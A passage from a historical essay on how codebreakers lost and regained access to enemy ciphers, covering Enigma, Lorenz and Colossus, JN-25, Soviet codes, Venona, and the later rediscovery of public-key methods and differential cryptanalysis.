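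Both relied on the repeated letter occasionally coming out as the same cipher letter both times. For example, an operator might send KIE openly, followed by the indicator SPESNT, which has S in first and fourth place. Such a repeat could happen only at a machine position with chains of a single letter. The Poles knew from their card index that about 40 per cent of positions had such chains, so each indicator with a repeat ruled out about 60 per cent of the possible settings. Ten such indicators would leave about 11 settings (105,456 × 0.4¹⁰), few enough to test by hand.

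Henryk Zygalski devised a way to do this elimination with perforated sheets of paper. For each rotor order he needed 26 large sheets, one for each position of the left-hand rotor. A hole in a sheet marked a position of the other two rotors at which the coincidence could occur. Staff stacked the sheets, shifting each according to the letters the operator had sent unenciphered. Light came through the stack only at ring settings that fitted every indicator. The Poles cut about a thousand holes in each sheet with razor blades.

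Rejewski responded with the bomba, essentially three motor-driven cyclometers. It needed three messages in which the same letter, say W, appeared twice in the indicator. The machine ran through all 17,576 positions in about two hours to find one that could produce all three repetitions. The Poles built six, one for each rotor order. The method assumed that the plugboard left W unchanged. With five to eight cables in use, the chance that a given letter was unplugged ranged from 62 per cent (16 letters without a cable) to 38 per cent (10 letters without a cable).

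### From 6 rotor orders to 60

On 15 December 1938 the Germans added two rotors, IV and V, to the original three. An operator could arrange three rotors in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, but choosing three from five gave him 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The Poles now had to work out the wiring of both new rotors and test ten times as many rotor orders.

The Poles solved the new rotors' wirings by about the turn of the year, using messages from the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), the intelligence service of the SS and the Nazi party. The SD received the new rotors on the same day as everyone else, but its operators were still using the indicator procedure that the army had dropped in September. The operators all shared one indicator setting, so the Poles could join their indicators into chains as before. The Poles found a day on which one of the original rotors was in the right-hand slot and used the grill method. They then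 assumed that the other two slots held one known rotor and one new one, and calculated the new one's wiring the same way Rejewski had calculated the third rotor's in 1932.

The Poles could read the SD's messages because of another slip. The SD put its texts into a four-letter code before enciphering them, which at first hid the plain German that the Poles needed to complete the key. But the operators enciphered the word *ein* ("a") without encoding it first, apparently because the code had no group for it. The Poles used the word to complete the key, then broke the code.

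The larger number of rotor orders was harder to overcome. Covering all of them would have taken 54 more bomby. Before the change, the Poles had made only two of the six sets of sheets they needed, and now they needed 58 more. At 26 sheets a set, that meant 1,508 sheets and about 1.5 million holes. On 1 January 1939 the Germans also raised the number of plugboard cables to between seven and ten. The chance that the plugboard left a given letter unchanged fell to between 46 and 23 per cent, and the bomby became ineffective.

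For army messages, the Poles could use only their two sets of sheets, which covered 2 of the 60 rotor orders. If the Germans chose orders evenly, the sheets would work on about one day a month. Rejewski later insisted that the change was one of quantity, not of kind. His team knew how to find the keys but lacked the staff and money to do it. On 1 July 1939 the SD adopted the new procedure too, and the grill method stopped working on its messages.

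At a meeting in Pyry, near Warsaw, at the end of that month, the Poles showed British and French codebreakers everything they had. Bletchley Park used Zygalski's method to make sheets for all 60 orders. Welchman believes that Turing took a set to the Polish team, by then working near Paris, on 17 January 1940, and that both groups began to break keys immediately. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal history, also dates the first break of a wartime key to January 1940. The Poles had found the new wirings in about two weeks, but regular reading had taken 13 months to restore.

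### Three weeks in May 1940

All these methods depended on operators typing their three letters twice. Dilly Knox, the senior British codebreaker at Pyry, had pointed out that the Germans might stop the repetition at any moment. They stopped it on 1 May 1940, nine days before they attacked France. Operators then typed the letters only once, which made the sheets useless for the new indicators. The chronology in *The History of Hut 6* appears to put the change on 30 April. Welchman remembered it as coming after the invasion, but both dates are earlier.

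Hut 6 relied on German operators' bad habits to keep breaking their ciphers. Some operators chose predictable letters, such as neighbours on the keyboard or parts of a word. Bletchley called these lapses cillies. *The History of Hut 6* gives a later example from a German police network in April 1944. The groups that the operator sent openly included WIR, UCH and IGA. Hut 6 guessed that the hidden groups between them were BRA, ENZ and RET, completing the sentence *Wir brauchen Zigaretten*, "We need cigarettes". Another kind of cilli occurred when an operator used the final position of his rotors from one message as the open setting for the next. Codebreakers could then count back by the length of the first message to find its hidden starting position.

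The other lapse, the Herivel tip, was named after John Herivel, a new recruit. He imagined an operator who adjusted the rings in the morning and then sent his first message without moving the rotors far from where he had left them. The operator's first open setting would be close to the day's ring settings. If several operators did this, their first settings would cluster, and Hut 6 could start with that cluster rather than all 17,576 possibilities.

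*Hut 3*, an article about the section that turned these decrypts into intelligence reports, dates the renewed reading of Red, the air force's main key, to 22 May. After this three-week gap, Hut 6 read Red every day. Hand methods would not have been enough for the rest of the war, but they gave Hut 6 current messages to study for cribs. Bombes, which began to arrive that summer, tested cribs and did not use the doubled indicator, so the change in May did not affect them.

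Welchman writes that work on the bombe began in August 1939, nine months before Hut 6 lost the use of the sheets. He also argues that Hut 6 recovered only because it had already recruited staff and arranged close cooperation with the radio intercept stations. He may emphasise this organisation because he was largely responsible for it, but cillies and the Herivel tip worked best with many messages from the same day. A small team working on individual intercepts would have found fewer of these clues.

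### Losing one key at a time

For most of the next four years, no change shut Hut 6 out of army and air force traffic as a whole. *The History of Hut 6* records 79 breaks in one month of 1941 and 945 in one month of mid-1944. A break usually meant finding one network's key for one day. The Germans made the work harder when the air force began changing its rotor order twice a day in 1941 and the army three times a day in 1942. But Hut 6's largest losses were on individual networks, often because of changes that did not affect the Enigma machine.

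Orange, an SS key, carried administrative messages, including some about concentration camps. In 1942 several camps reported their prisoner numbers to Berlin each morning in a separate figure code. Hut 6 solved that code in April and found that clerks made it by writing the digits from 1 to 0 above the first five pairs of letters in the day's Orange plugboard. Solving the short reports therefore revealed half the plugboard. From May 1942 to January 1943 Hut 6 broke an average of 19 days' keys a month. Then the SS moved the reports from radio to land-lines, and from February to August 1943 the average fell to seven, which *The History of Hut 6* calls a "catastrophic decline". Hut 6 might have kept more of its access by using far more bombe time on Orange, but other keys carried more important messages. Codebreakers can lose an advantage when keeping it would take too many resources, even if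 they still have a method.

Hut 6 partly regained its ability to break Orange in 1944, when the key's operators again chose guessable settings. That September the Germans introduced a procedure that Hut 6 called CY, which effectively ruled out cillies. *The History of Hut 6* records only two fairly good ways of breaking the key after that, both cribs. After those cribs stopped working, Hut 6 broke Orange on only a few isolated days.

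The operators of Roulette, a police key, put addresses and signatures in the middle of messages, so Hut 6 could not use them as cribs. *The History of Hut 6* describes this as an example of how easily the Germans could have defeated cribs if they had been thorough. Hut 6 relied instead on messages that the police had also sent in a simpler hand cipher, which another section at Bletchley could read. In September 1944 the police replaced the hand cipher with a much better one. Roulette breaks fell from 12 in August to 2, 1 and 0 in the next three months, then rose to 7 in December, after the other section had made progress with the new hand cipher.

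The Germans soon abandoned some changes. In 1942 one radio link of the German air force's interception service, which used a key called Mustard, began to use different ring settings for every message. Operators derived the settings from digits in the message's preamble, using a substitution that changed daily. To recover the full substitution, Hut 6 had to break the ordinary Mustard key and then several of the link's messages. The Germans dropped the system after a month or two, presumably because it was too much trouble for their operators.

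### The rewirable reflector

The change that most worried the codebreakers was a reflector that could be rewired with movable plugs. The reflector's wiring had always been fixed, so once Bletchley knew it, the codebreakers could build it into their methods. Ostwald and Weierud (2016) found in *History and Modern Cryptanalysis of Enigma's Pluggable Reflector* that Enigma's makers had proposed the pluggable version in 1929, but the army's cipher office had declined it. The German forces ordered more than 11,000 of them in 1940, but the air force did not put the reflector into service until 1 January 1944.

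Reflector D had one permanent pair of contacts, and the operator could pair the other 24 however he liked. That gives 23 × 21 × 19 × … × 3 × 1 possible wirings, or about 316 billion. A standard bombe run was set up for one particular reflector wiring, so it was of little use if the codebreakers didn't know the new wiring.

Yet Bletchley knew the first wiring by 2 January. An American wartime report on Codes and Ciphers describes how. On 27 December, an intercepted message in clear text had asked whether another station had received its "Dora", the German name for the new reflector. On the day of the change, most stations kept the old reflector. Those in Norway switched to the new one but used the same rotor order, ring settings and plugboard as the stations that had not changed.

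The codebreakers could find that shared key from messages sent with the old reflector. If they could also guess the text of a message sent with the new one, they could trace each plain letter and its cipher letter through the plugboard and rotors to two contacts on the reflector. Those two contacts had to be connected. A crib of about 30 letters would, on average, be enough to find every pair.

On 11 January some of the Norwegian messages failed to decrypt, and the codebreakers realised that operators could change the wiring. By 1 March they had found seven different wirings. According to Crypto Museum's *Umkehrwalze D*, operators disliked the reflector because they had to partly dismantle the machine to rewire it, and the air force changed the wiring only about every ten days. Users of the two reflectors shared key sheets and had to exchange messages. They made many mistakes, and British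 intercept stations sometimes overheard them arguing.

A US Army report written soon after the war, which Ostwald and Weierud quote, concludes that if the Germans had adopted reflector D everywhere, "only a trickle of solutions would have resulted". With too little plain text to find cribs for later messages, the codebreakers would then have lost even that trickle. The history of an army key called Greenshank makes this believable. *The History of Hut 6* records that Greenshank had probably received reflector D by March 1943 and that Hut 6 broke it by hand, with a special method, between November 1943 and May 1944.

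A sudden change across all networks in January 1944 would have done the most damage. By November 1944 Bletchley could use Duenna, an American machine for finding unknown reflector wirings, and a second machine, the Autoscritcher, was ready by spring 1945. In late March 1945 Codes and Ciphers' *Tentative List of Enigma and Other Machine Usages* (1945), an Allied document, still described reflector D as "widespread though not yet universal".

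The late changes increased the demand for machines even when they did not stop the codebreaking. Bletchley's standard bombes made 107,189 runs in June 1944 and 204,114 in December. The fighting in France added keys and messages, so German security measures did not cause all of that increase.

### Lorenz and Colossus

The German army's highest headquarters exchanged messages using a teleprinter cipher machine made by the Lorenz company. Bletchley called the machine Tunny. Teleprinters represent each letter by five elements, each either 0 or 1. For each letter of the message, the machine generated a second letter, the key, and combined the two one element at a time. Two equal elements gave 0, and two different ones gave 1. Combining the result with the same key letter restored the original.

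Twelve wheels produced the key. Five of them, the chi wheels, moved one step with every letter. Another five, the psi wheels, moved only some of the time, and the last two controlled when the psi wheels moved. Together the wheels had 501 small pins, which the Germans could switch on or off. Codebreakers had to find the pattern of pins, which stayed the same for a period, and the wheels' starting positions for each message.

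Bletchley worked out this design without seeing a machine. On 30 August 1941 an operator sent a message of about 4,000 letters twice, with the same starting positions but slightly different wording. Combining two such messages, which codebreakers call a depth, cancels the key and leaves the two plain texts combined with each other. John Tiltman separated the texts and recovered the key, and by early 1942 William Tutte had deduced the structure of the wheels from it.

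At first operators sent twelve letters unenciphered to show the wheels' starting positions. Bletchley could build up the wheel patterns by comparing messages with related indicators and guessing the messages' opening words. In 1942 the operators began starting messages with nonsense, which Bletchley called *quatsch*. According to an internal history on Codes and Ciphers, staff studied German plain text and concluded that the old method might still work, though very slowly. They never had to try it, because on 5 September the Germans sent another depth, which supplied enough key to find the patterns with a technique Turing had recently invented.

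In October 1942 the Germans began to replace the twelve-letter indicators with numbers from a printed list. Bletchley could still see when two messages had the same number and therefore formed a depth, but the number revealed nothing about the wheels. The following month Tutte found a statistical method that needed only one long message if Bletchley knew the wheel patterns. It relied on the changes between each letter and the next. When codebreakers removed the effect of the first two chi wheels, the changes in the first two elements agreed about 55 per cent of the time if the starting positions were correct, and about half the time if they were wrong.

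The first two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which made 1,271 combinations. In a message of 5,000 letters, a wrong combination would produce about 2,500 agreements, usually within 35 either way, and the right one would produce about 2,750. The difference was clear, but finding it took more than six million comparisons.

The Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus to do this electronically. The first machine began work at Bletchley in February 1944. It read the message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 letters a second and counted the agreements, so a message of 5,000 letters took about 21 minutes. An improved model arrived in June. It tested five combinations at once and took just over four minutes.

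Until the summer of 1944, the Germans changed the patterns on the chi and psi wheels once a month. Once Bletchley had found a link's patterns, usually from a depth, it could use them for weeks. On 1 August the Germans began to change every pattern daily. Bletchley then had to find about thirty times as many sets of patterns for each link, and it could not wait for a depth every day.

Colossus could do much of this work because Jack Good and Donald Michie had found earlier in 1944 that, beyond its original task, it could also find wheel patterns from a message's cipher text. The method required long messages and a lot of machine time, and Bletchley had ten Colossi by the end of the war. The codebreakers continued to read Tunny until Germany surrendered, but they would have had no Colossus to use if the daily changes had begun a year earlier.

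Experience with Enigma helped Bletchley to staff this new work. The internal history, published as the *General Report on Tunny* (2001), lists the codebreakers who joined the section that ran the machines. Of the first 13, who arrived by July 1944, 12 had codebreaking experience, including 5 who had worked on Enigma. Only 3 of the next 16 did. By then the section could take people from universities and other war jobs and train them.

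### What carried over

Each gap in this table is how long the codebreakers took to read messages usefully again or, where stated, to recover a particular part of what they had lost.

| Change | Method lost | Replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1937: new reflector | Card catalogue | Second catalogue; slower methods meanwhile | Most of a year to remake the cards |
| 15 September 1938: operators choose the indicator setting | Chains of indicators | Bomba and perforated sheets | One or two weeks to devise; longer to build |
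| 15 December 1938: rotors IV and V | Coverage of all rotor orders | Wirings from SD traffic; British sheets | About two weeks for the wirings; 13 months for regular reading |
| 1 May 1940: doubled indicator ends | Perforated sheets | Cillies and the Herivel tip, then bombes | Three weeks |
| October 1942: new Lorenz indicators | Comparison of indicators | Depths, then statistical tests by machine | Partial reading until machines arrived in 1943 |
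| Early 1943: camp reports leave the radio | Half the Orange plugboard | Cillies and occasional cribs | Never fully restored |
| 1 January 1944: reflector D on air force keys | Bombe runs with a known reflector | Wirings found through shared keys | One day for the first wiring |
| 1 August 1944: daily Lorenz patterns | Patterns that lasted a month | Colossus used to find new patterns | No general blackout |
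| September 1944: new police hand cipher | Cribs for Roulette | Breaks into the new hand cipher | About three months |

The codebreakers' knowledge often remained useful after a method had stopped working. Zygalski worked out where to put the holes in his sheets from the kind of information that the Poles had collected for their catalogue, and the Poles developed the bomba from the cyclometer. Welchman argues that the British bombe owed much less to the bomba than many writers have assumed. He lists four new ideas in the bombe and traces only one feature to the Polish machine, the automatic driving of several sets of rotors through every position. The most valuable information the Poles gave Britain was the wiring of the rotors, which remained in use until 1945.

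Two of the fastest recoveries were possible because some Germans had changed their procedures or equipment and others had not. Codebreakers worked out the wiring of rotors IV and V from the SD's messages, which still used the old procedure, and the first wiring of reflector D from stations that kept the old reflector. The changes were uneven partly because a large organisation had to stay in contact while making them. The air force had to distribute thousands of reflectors, and it could not stop communicating with units that were still waiting for theirs. In May 1940 the old and new procedures overlapped much less, and Hut 6 had to rely on careless operators instead.

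Hut 6 never broke T.G.D., the Security Police key, during the war. *The History of Hut 6* reports that the Poles had broken it by 1937, so T.G.D. may have been the SD network that later helped them so much. As far as anyone in Hut 6 knew, the key's operators never made cillies, and nobody found a convincing case of a message repeated from another key. The intercept stations had more urgent work and never covered T.G.D. continuously, so Hut 6 could not say whether a full-scale attack would have succeeded.

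## How other codebreaking advantages ended

Codebreakers regained most of the access they lost when the Germans changed army and air force Enigma. The Germans kept the same basic machine until 1945, so knowledge of one version helped with the next. This record may make recovery look easier than it usually is, since Enigma is famous largely because codebreakers kept getting back into it. Other governments abandoned a compromised system altogether, and several of the codebreakers who lost access that way never regained it.

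### Britain publishes its decrypts

After the First World War GC&CS turned to Soviet messages. Peterson explains in *Before BOURBON*, a study from the internal journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), that the German government had adopted one-time pads, which left little German traffic worth attacking. GC&CS also employed Ernst Fetterlein, a refugee who had been the tsar's chief cryptanalyst and found the early Soviet codes easy to break.

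The decrypts showed that the Soviet government was trying to subvert India and was sending money to socialists in England. In August 1920 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, let the newspapers print some of them, hoping to embarrass the Soviets into behaving better. In December the Soviets stopped all radio traffic and sent their messages by courier instead. They resumed transmitting in March 1921 with a more secure cipher, which GC&CS broke within weeks. GC&CS then sent decrypts to the cabinet and warned in a note that intelligence used for publicity "will be lost to us".

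Two years later, the government ignored the warning and used decrypts in a protest note to the Soviet foreign minister. The Soviets changed their codes again, and this time Fetterlein reportedly took until the end of 1925 to break them.

In May 1927 police raided the London offices of ARCOS, a Soviet trading company. According to Grey Dynamics' *The ARCOS Raid*, the government then published deciphered Soviet telegrams in a white paper arguing that it had conclusive proof of Soviet subversion. The Soviet government responded by putting one department of its secret police in charge of all codes and ciphers. It trained selected party members in cryptography, modernised some of the elaborate tsarist-era systems, and introduced new precautions that included one-time pads.

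How much Britain lost is unclear. The usual account is that high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages became unreadable in 1927, but Peterson reports that Fetterlein kept supplying important decrypts until he retired in 1938. Peterson also dates the pads to 1923 in one passage and to shortly after the white paper in another. Perhaps some offices adopted them early and the secret police later extended their use. Some Soviet-controlled traffic certainly stayed readable. From 1931 to 1934 John Tiltman, who later separated the two long Tunny messages, worked mainly on the secret radio network of the Communist International, the Moscow-led association of communist parties. He wrote that GC&CS read virtually all of it, so one-time pads can't have been protecting that network properly.

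Germany also learned about British codebreaking in 1927, from decrypts made during the First World War. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) describes how an American lawyer gained access in London in 1925 to a file of more than 10,000 messages solved by Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section. The lawyer took several hundred decrypts out of Britain and gave them to the German government two years later in connection with a lawsuit. Within weeks, the German army and Foreign Office began urgent work on their ciphers. The NSA paper credits this work with a large increase in one-time pads and with the plugboard version of Enigma. If that is right, the leak led to the trillions of plugboard settings that Bletchley Park had to get around in the Second World War.

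### Why a one-time pad cannot be broken

A one-time pad is a book of random digits that only the sender and recipient have copies of. Suppose that 4071 means "attack" in a codebook. The sender adds the next unused group from the pad, say 6285, to 4071 digit by digit without carrying, so 7 + 8 gives 5 rather than 15. The result is 0256. The recipient subtracts 6285 in the same way to get 4071 back. Both then destroy their copies of the page.

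A codebreaker who intercepts 0256 could try every possible pad group. If the group was 6285, the message is "attack". If it was 1908, the message is "withdraw", since 9358 + 1908 also gives 0256. Every other entry in the codebook has a pad group that would fit too, and all 10,000 pad groups are equally likely. So for any message M and cipher text C, the probability of seeing C if the message is M is 1/10,000. Bayes' rule then gives

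P(M | C) = P(M).

The codebreaker learns from the interception only that somebody sent four digits. More computing power would not help, because the correct answer looks no different from the wrong ones. With Enigma, by contrast, almost every wrong key turned a long message into nonsense, so a codebreaker who tried the right key could recognise it.

This proof fails if the sender uses a page twice. If he also enciphers "withdraw" with 6285, he sends 5533. Subtracting one cipher text from the other gives 0256 − 5533 = 5723, the same as 4071 − 9358. The pad cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two code groups. The two messages form a depth, like the one Tiltman used to break into Tunny.

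Pads are also hard to supply. The two sides need a random digit for every digit they will ever send, and somebody has to deliver the pads by hand. A hundred ships would need 4,950 sets of pads for every pair to correspond privately. Navies with heavy radio traffic therefore often used the same addition with a book of random numbers that many ships shared and used repeatedly.

### JN-25 and Naval Cypher No. 3

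The Americans called the Japanese navy's main operational code JN-25. To encrypt a message, a clerk replaced each word or phrase with a five-digit group from a codebook. The clerk then chose a starting point in a second book of random groups, called additives, and added one to each code group in sequence. Over time many messages used the same stretch of additives, and US Navy codebreakers could line up those messages so that groups with the same additive fell in the same column.

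The Japanese made this easier by using only code groups divisible by three, so that recipients could detect errors in transmission. Codebreakers who had ten messages enciphered with the same additive could subtract a guess from all ten and check whether every result was divisible by three. An unrelated wrong guess would pass only about once in 59,000 tries (3¹⁰). After removing the additives, the codebreakers still had to work out what each code group meant.

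The Japanese navy often replaced its codebooks and additive books. NSA's account of the code lists a new codebook on 1 December 1940 and new additive books six months later, again in August 1941, and again on 4 December 1941, three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. A new additive book did not change the meaning of the code groups, but the codebreakers could not see those groups until they worked out the new numbers. After each change they had to start again almost from the beginning. Before Pearl Harbor they could read only 10 to 15 per cent of the code, according to NSA's account of the Battle of Midway.

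The additive book of December 1941 stayed in force for nearly six months, and the codebreakers caught up. In the spring of 1942 Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii saw references to an operation against a place the Japanese called AF, which Rochefort suspected was Midway Atoll. At American request, the garrison there reported in an unencrypted message that it was short of fresh water, and the Japanese soon reported the same about AF. Safford, a US Navy captain and codebreaker, writes that on 14 May the unit read a message setting the attack for 4 June, a week earlier than expected. The Americans had to recall two aircraft carriers from the South Pacific at top speed.

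In late May the Japanese navy brought in a new codebook and new additives. It had planned to do so weeks earlier but had not managed to deliver the books to all its ships. Rochefort's unit lost most of its access, but the Americans already knew where and when the attack would come, and they sank four Japanese carriers. For some months afterwards they could read only fragments of the main code, because they had to collect enough new messages to rebuild both books. They relied heavily on traffic analysis, which studies who is transmitting to whom, from where and how often. By April 1943 they could again read enough to learn the travel plans of the Japanese commander, Isoroku Yamamoto, and shoot down his aircraft. If the new books had reached the fleet on time, the Americans might have been able to read only fragments of the code when the attack on Midway began.

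British naval ciphers had the same weakness. The B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, had solved the Royal Navy's older code by 1935. Keegan describes how it used that code to attack the newer Naval Cypher, and by April 1940 it was reading as much as 30 per cent of British transmissions. The British replaced both systems in August 1940, and the B-Dienst had less success until June 1941, when the British introduced Naval Cypher No. 3 for transatlantic communications. Reading this convoy cipher helped U-boats find their targets during the Shark blackout. By December 1942 the B-Dienst was reading 80 per cent of messages sent in it.

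Extra British precautions stopped the Germans from reading convoy messages on 15 December 1942, but only until February. After that, the Germans sometimes read orders to a convoy ten or twenty hours before the convoy carried them out. The British ended this in June 1943 by distributing an entirely new cipher, and the Germans did not regain access.

The British had taken two years to replace the cipher. Some of the best evidence that the Germans were reading it came from U-boat messages, which mentioned convoy movements that the Germans could hardly have known about in any other way. The Shark blackout hid those messages from Bletchley for most of 1942, so it probably also protected the B-Dienst's access by making it harder for the British to notice the breach.

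### Rommel's "good source"

In 1942, the British learned of another leak by reading enemy messages. Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, had been radioing detailed reports on British forces to Washington. An Italian employee of the US embassy in Rome had stolen the codebook, so German and Italian codebreakers only had to solve the encipherment on top of it. Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, called these decrypts his "good source".

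*The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, a memoir by Flicke, an officer of the German intercept service, describes how quickly the system could work. At about eight one morning, Fellers reported a British plan to drop saboteurs on Rommel's airfields that night. A German station copied the message, and a codebreaker in Berlin had it by nine and deciphered it by ten. Rommel received it at half past eleven, more than twelve hours before the raid. According to Flicke, the British succeeded only at one airfield that had ignored the warning.

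According to the memoir, the Germans first solved messages in July 1941, though they could not yet read them completely. According to HistoryNet, the good source lasted only six months and eleven days. Both accounts date its end to late June 1942. The attaché's messages stopped on 29 June, and when they resumed, the Americans were using a system that the Germans never solved. The codebreakers' earlier success had depended heavily on the stolen codebook, so their own methods were less useful once the Americans abandoned that code.

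Accounts differ on why the Americans changed the code. Flicke blames a play he heard on German radio on 27 June, in which an actor playing the American attaché in Cairo discussed his reports to Washington. The wartime head of Italian military intelligence thought the British had become more careful about what they told Fellers. In an American diplomatic telegram released by NSA, a contact at the Vatican warns that the Axis has deciphered a message from Cairo. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* describes an investigation at Bletchley Park. On 2 May two Enigma messages to Rommel's headquarters quoted "a good source" on British divisions unfit for combat, and more such messages soon followed. The Bletchley account is the most convincing, because it shows the British were looking for the leak almost two months before the radio play.

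The effect on the fighting is also disputed. Flicke thought the loss of the messages stopped Rommel at El Alamein. The Central Intelligence Agency, which published this part of his memoir, added a note warning that Flicke habitually exaggerated the influence of intercepts and that Rommel also lacked tanks and guns. RealClearHistory's *Intelligence Isn't Always Decisive* (2024) likewise argues that the intercepts did not decide the campaign. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an attack on 10 July, eleven days after the attaché's messages stopped, in which Rommel also lost his field intercept company, Unit 621. It is therefore difficult to tell from his later failures how much the attaché code alone had helped him.

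### Black Friday

By 1948 the US Army Security Agency had broken messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The Korean War* (2005) compares the results favourably with those of the Second World War. On 25 August the Americans intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff telling many recipients to send enciphered messages only by land-line. The radio links went off the air one by one, according to NSA's official history of Cold War codebreaking, and returned with new systems and procedures.

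American codebreakers called this Black Friday, although 25 August was a Wednesday. *The Korean War* says the losses occurred over several months and that none came at the end of a week. PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History*, which draws on Stephen Budiansky's book *Code Warriors*, dates the decisive change to 1 November, when dummy messages replaced the real traffic on military, naval and police links. Real traffic returned the next spring in much stronger systems. These accounts are consistent if the August order began a programme that took the Soviets several months to complete.

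The people who had lost access could not agree on the cause, according to discussions reported in NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995). British intelligence officials suggested four explanations: preparation for war, a methodical effort to improve security, a temporary withdrawal to repair defects, or a response to a leak. They could rule out only preparation for war. Colonel Harold Hayes, the head of the Army Security Agency, favoured a leak. Captain Joseph Wenger, his counterpart in the navy, thought the Soviets were probably just improving their security. In January 1949 the board that supervised American codebreaking decided to act as if there had been a leak, and restricted what each employee and customer could know.

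That assumption was probably correct. William Weisband, a Russian linguist at the Army Security Agency, was working for Soviet intelligence, which had recruited him in 1934. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* concludes that he "probably" alerted the Soviets. According to NSA's official history, several causes may have combined, since the Soviets could also have learned about their ciphers' weaknesses by questioning captured German codebreakers. The cause mattered to the Americans because improved Soviet security called for better codebreaking, which a spy could also have betrayed.

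The losses wiped out several years of work, and the Americans did not regain access quickly. In 1956 a navy captain proposed a massive computer attack on Soviet ciphers, which would have required 900 more people. The following year an expert panel advised continuing the work in case Soviet operators made mistakes, but was pessimistic about its long-term prospects. NSA released the history with long deletions, so the public version may omit later successes. Even so, high-level Soviet ciphers were clearly still a major problem nine years after Black Friday.

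The Americans partly made up for the loss by using other sources. During 1948 the staff working on Soviet communications in Washington rose from 675 to 1,073, while the number of cryptanalysts among them fell by about 5 per cent. The number of traffic analysts grew from 104 to 156, and the number of Russian linguists more than doubled. The linguists read unenciphered telegrams between Soviet ministries, research institutes and factories. A later NSA study treats these plain-language messages as a major contribution to American intelligence. They revealed a lot about the Soviet economy and defence industry, but they could not replace reading the army's orders. NSA's official history notes that in the early 1950s enciphered messages from army garrisons revealed little more than which units were where.

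### Venona and the messages already recorded

The Soviets could protect only the messages they had not yet sent. American and British stations and telegraph companies had already copied thousands of older ones. In 1943, American codebreakers began a serious attack on those sent by Soviet diplomats and spies, a project that became known as Venona.

The spies' messages were encoded with a codebook and then enciphered with one-time pads, which should have made them unbreakable. But for a few months in early 1942, Soviet printers made second copies of many pad pages and bound them into other pads. Two messages sent years and continents apart could be enciphered with the same page. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* attributes the breakthrough to this careless reuse. The codebreakers had to find such pairs among the messages they had recorded, recover the shared pad digits and then reconstruct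 the codebook.

The linguist Meredith Gardner did much of the work on the codebook. When a word was not in the book, the Soviet clerk sent a group meaning "spell", then the letters, then a group meaning "end spell". Gardner identified those two groups, which gave him many of his early entries. In December 1946 he read part of a 1944 message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

Some of the material that helped Gardner had also been obtained years earlier. Finnish troops took partly burnt codebooks from the Soviet consulate in Petsamo in 1941, and copies reached him through captured German files. The codebooks covered only one version of the code, but they showed him how the Soviets organised such books. In 1944 agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation burgled AMTORG, a Soviet trading company in New York, and took plain texts and their enciphered versions. The Bureau handed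 these over in 1948.

That same year Gardner's team translated a 1944 message containing a report from Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist on the American atomic bomb project. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, investigators used the message to identify him. His confession led them to other spies. According to NSA's history, the Bureau's own investigations produced most of the evidence, and prosecutors never used the decrypts in court.

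Soviet intelligence learned about Venona while this was happening. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer secretly working for the Soviets, was his service's liaison with the project. When the decrypts began to point to Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had also been passing on secrets, Philby warned him, and Maclean fled to Moscow. The Soviets could still help an exposed agent escape, but they could not make the recordings unreadable.

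All the readable messages that identified spies dated from 1946 or earlier. Each translation took about a year of one person's work, and the project continued until 1980, when the messages were about 35 years old. How long a recorded message stays valuable depends on how quickly its contents go out of date. Such slow work would have been almost worthless against U-boats, whose positions were outdated within days, but it was worthwhile against spies because a person who had worked for the Soviets in 1944 might still have access to secrets a decade later.

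### Methods that other people rediscover

A codebreaking agency may also have an advantage because it knows mathematics that outsiders don't. A foreign government can't take this advantage away by issuing a new codebook, but another mathematician may discover the same mathematics.

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the successor to GC&CS, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

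A example with small numbers shows how Williamson's method works. Two people publicly agree on 2 and 11. The first secretly chooses 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, and announces the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. The second secretly chooses 7, calculates 2⁷ = 128, and announces the remainder, 7. The first then raises 7 to the power 4, and the second raises 5 to the power 7. After dividing by 11, both get a remainder of 3, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 5 and 7, but needs one of the secret powers to calculate the key. Nobody has published a practical way to find those powers on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

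Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described one essentially like Cocks's the following year. GCHQ had been ahead by two years on Williamson's method, four on Cocks's and six on the basic idea. It had made little use of its lead and did not publicly reveal that it had been first until 1997.

Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers that scramble a block of text in several rounds, stayed secret for much longer. The codebreaker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the ciphertexts differ. In a weak cipher, some differences occur more often than they would by chance, which helps the codebreaker work out parts of the key. Tutte's attack on Tunny exploited a similar statistical bias.

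By 1974, IBM designers working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard knew of differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers. NSA already knew of it too. The designers strengthened the cipher against it but, at NSA's request, did not explain why. The technique stayed secret for at least 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

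The difference may be partly because academics had a good reason to look for public-key methods, since growing computer networks would need a way to share keys. Few people outside government worked on attacking modern ciphers until the Data Encryption Standard gave them a target. But two cases can't establish a typical lifetime for a secret method. They are also biased towards short lifetimes, because people outside an agency can't count methods they haven't yet found.

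### How long keys, systems and methods last

| Advantage | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| An Enigma key | The next entry in the printed table | Usually a day |
| A JN-25 additive book | A new book | About two to six months |
| The American attaché code | A new system | Six months to a year |
| Naval Cypher No. 3 | A new system | Two years, with a two-month gap |
| Practical public-key methods | Publication by outsiders | Two to four years |
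| Differential cryptanalysis | Publication by outsiders | At least 16 years |
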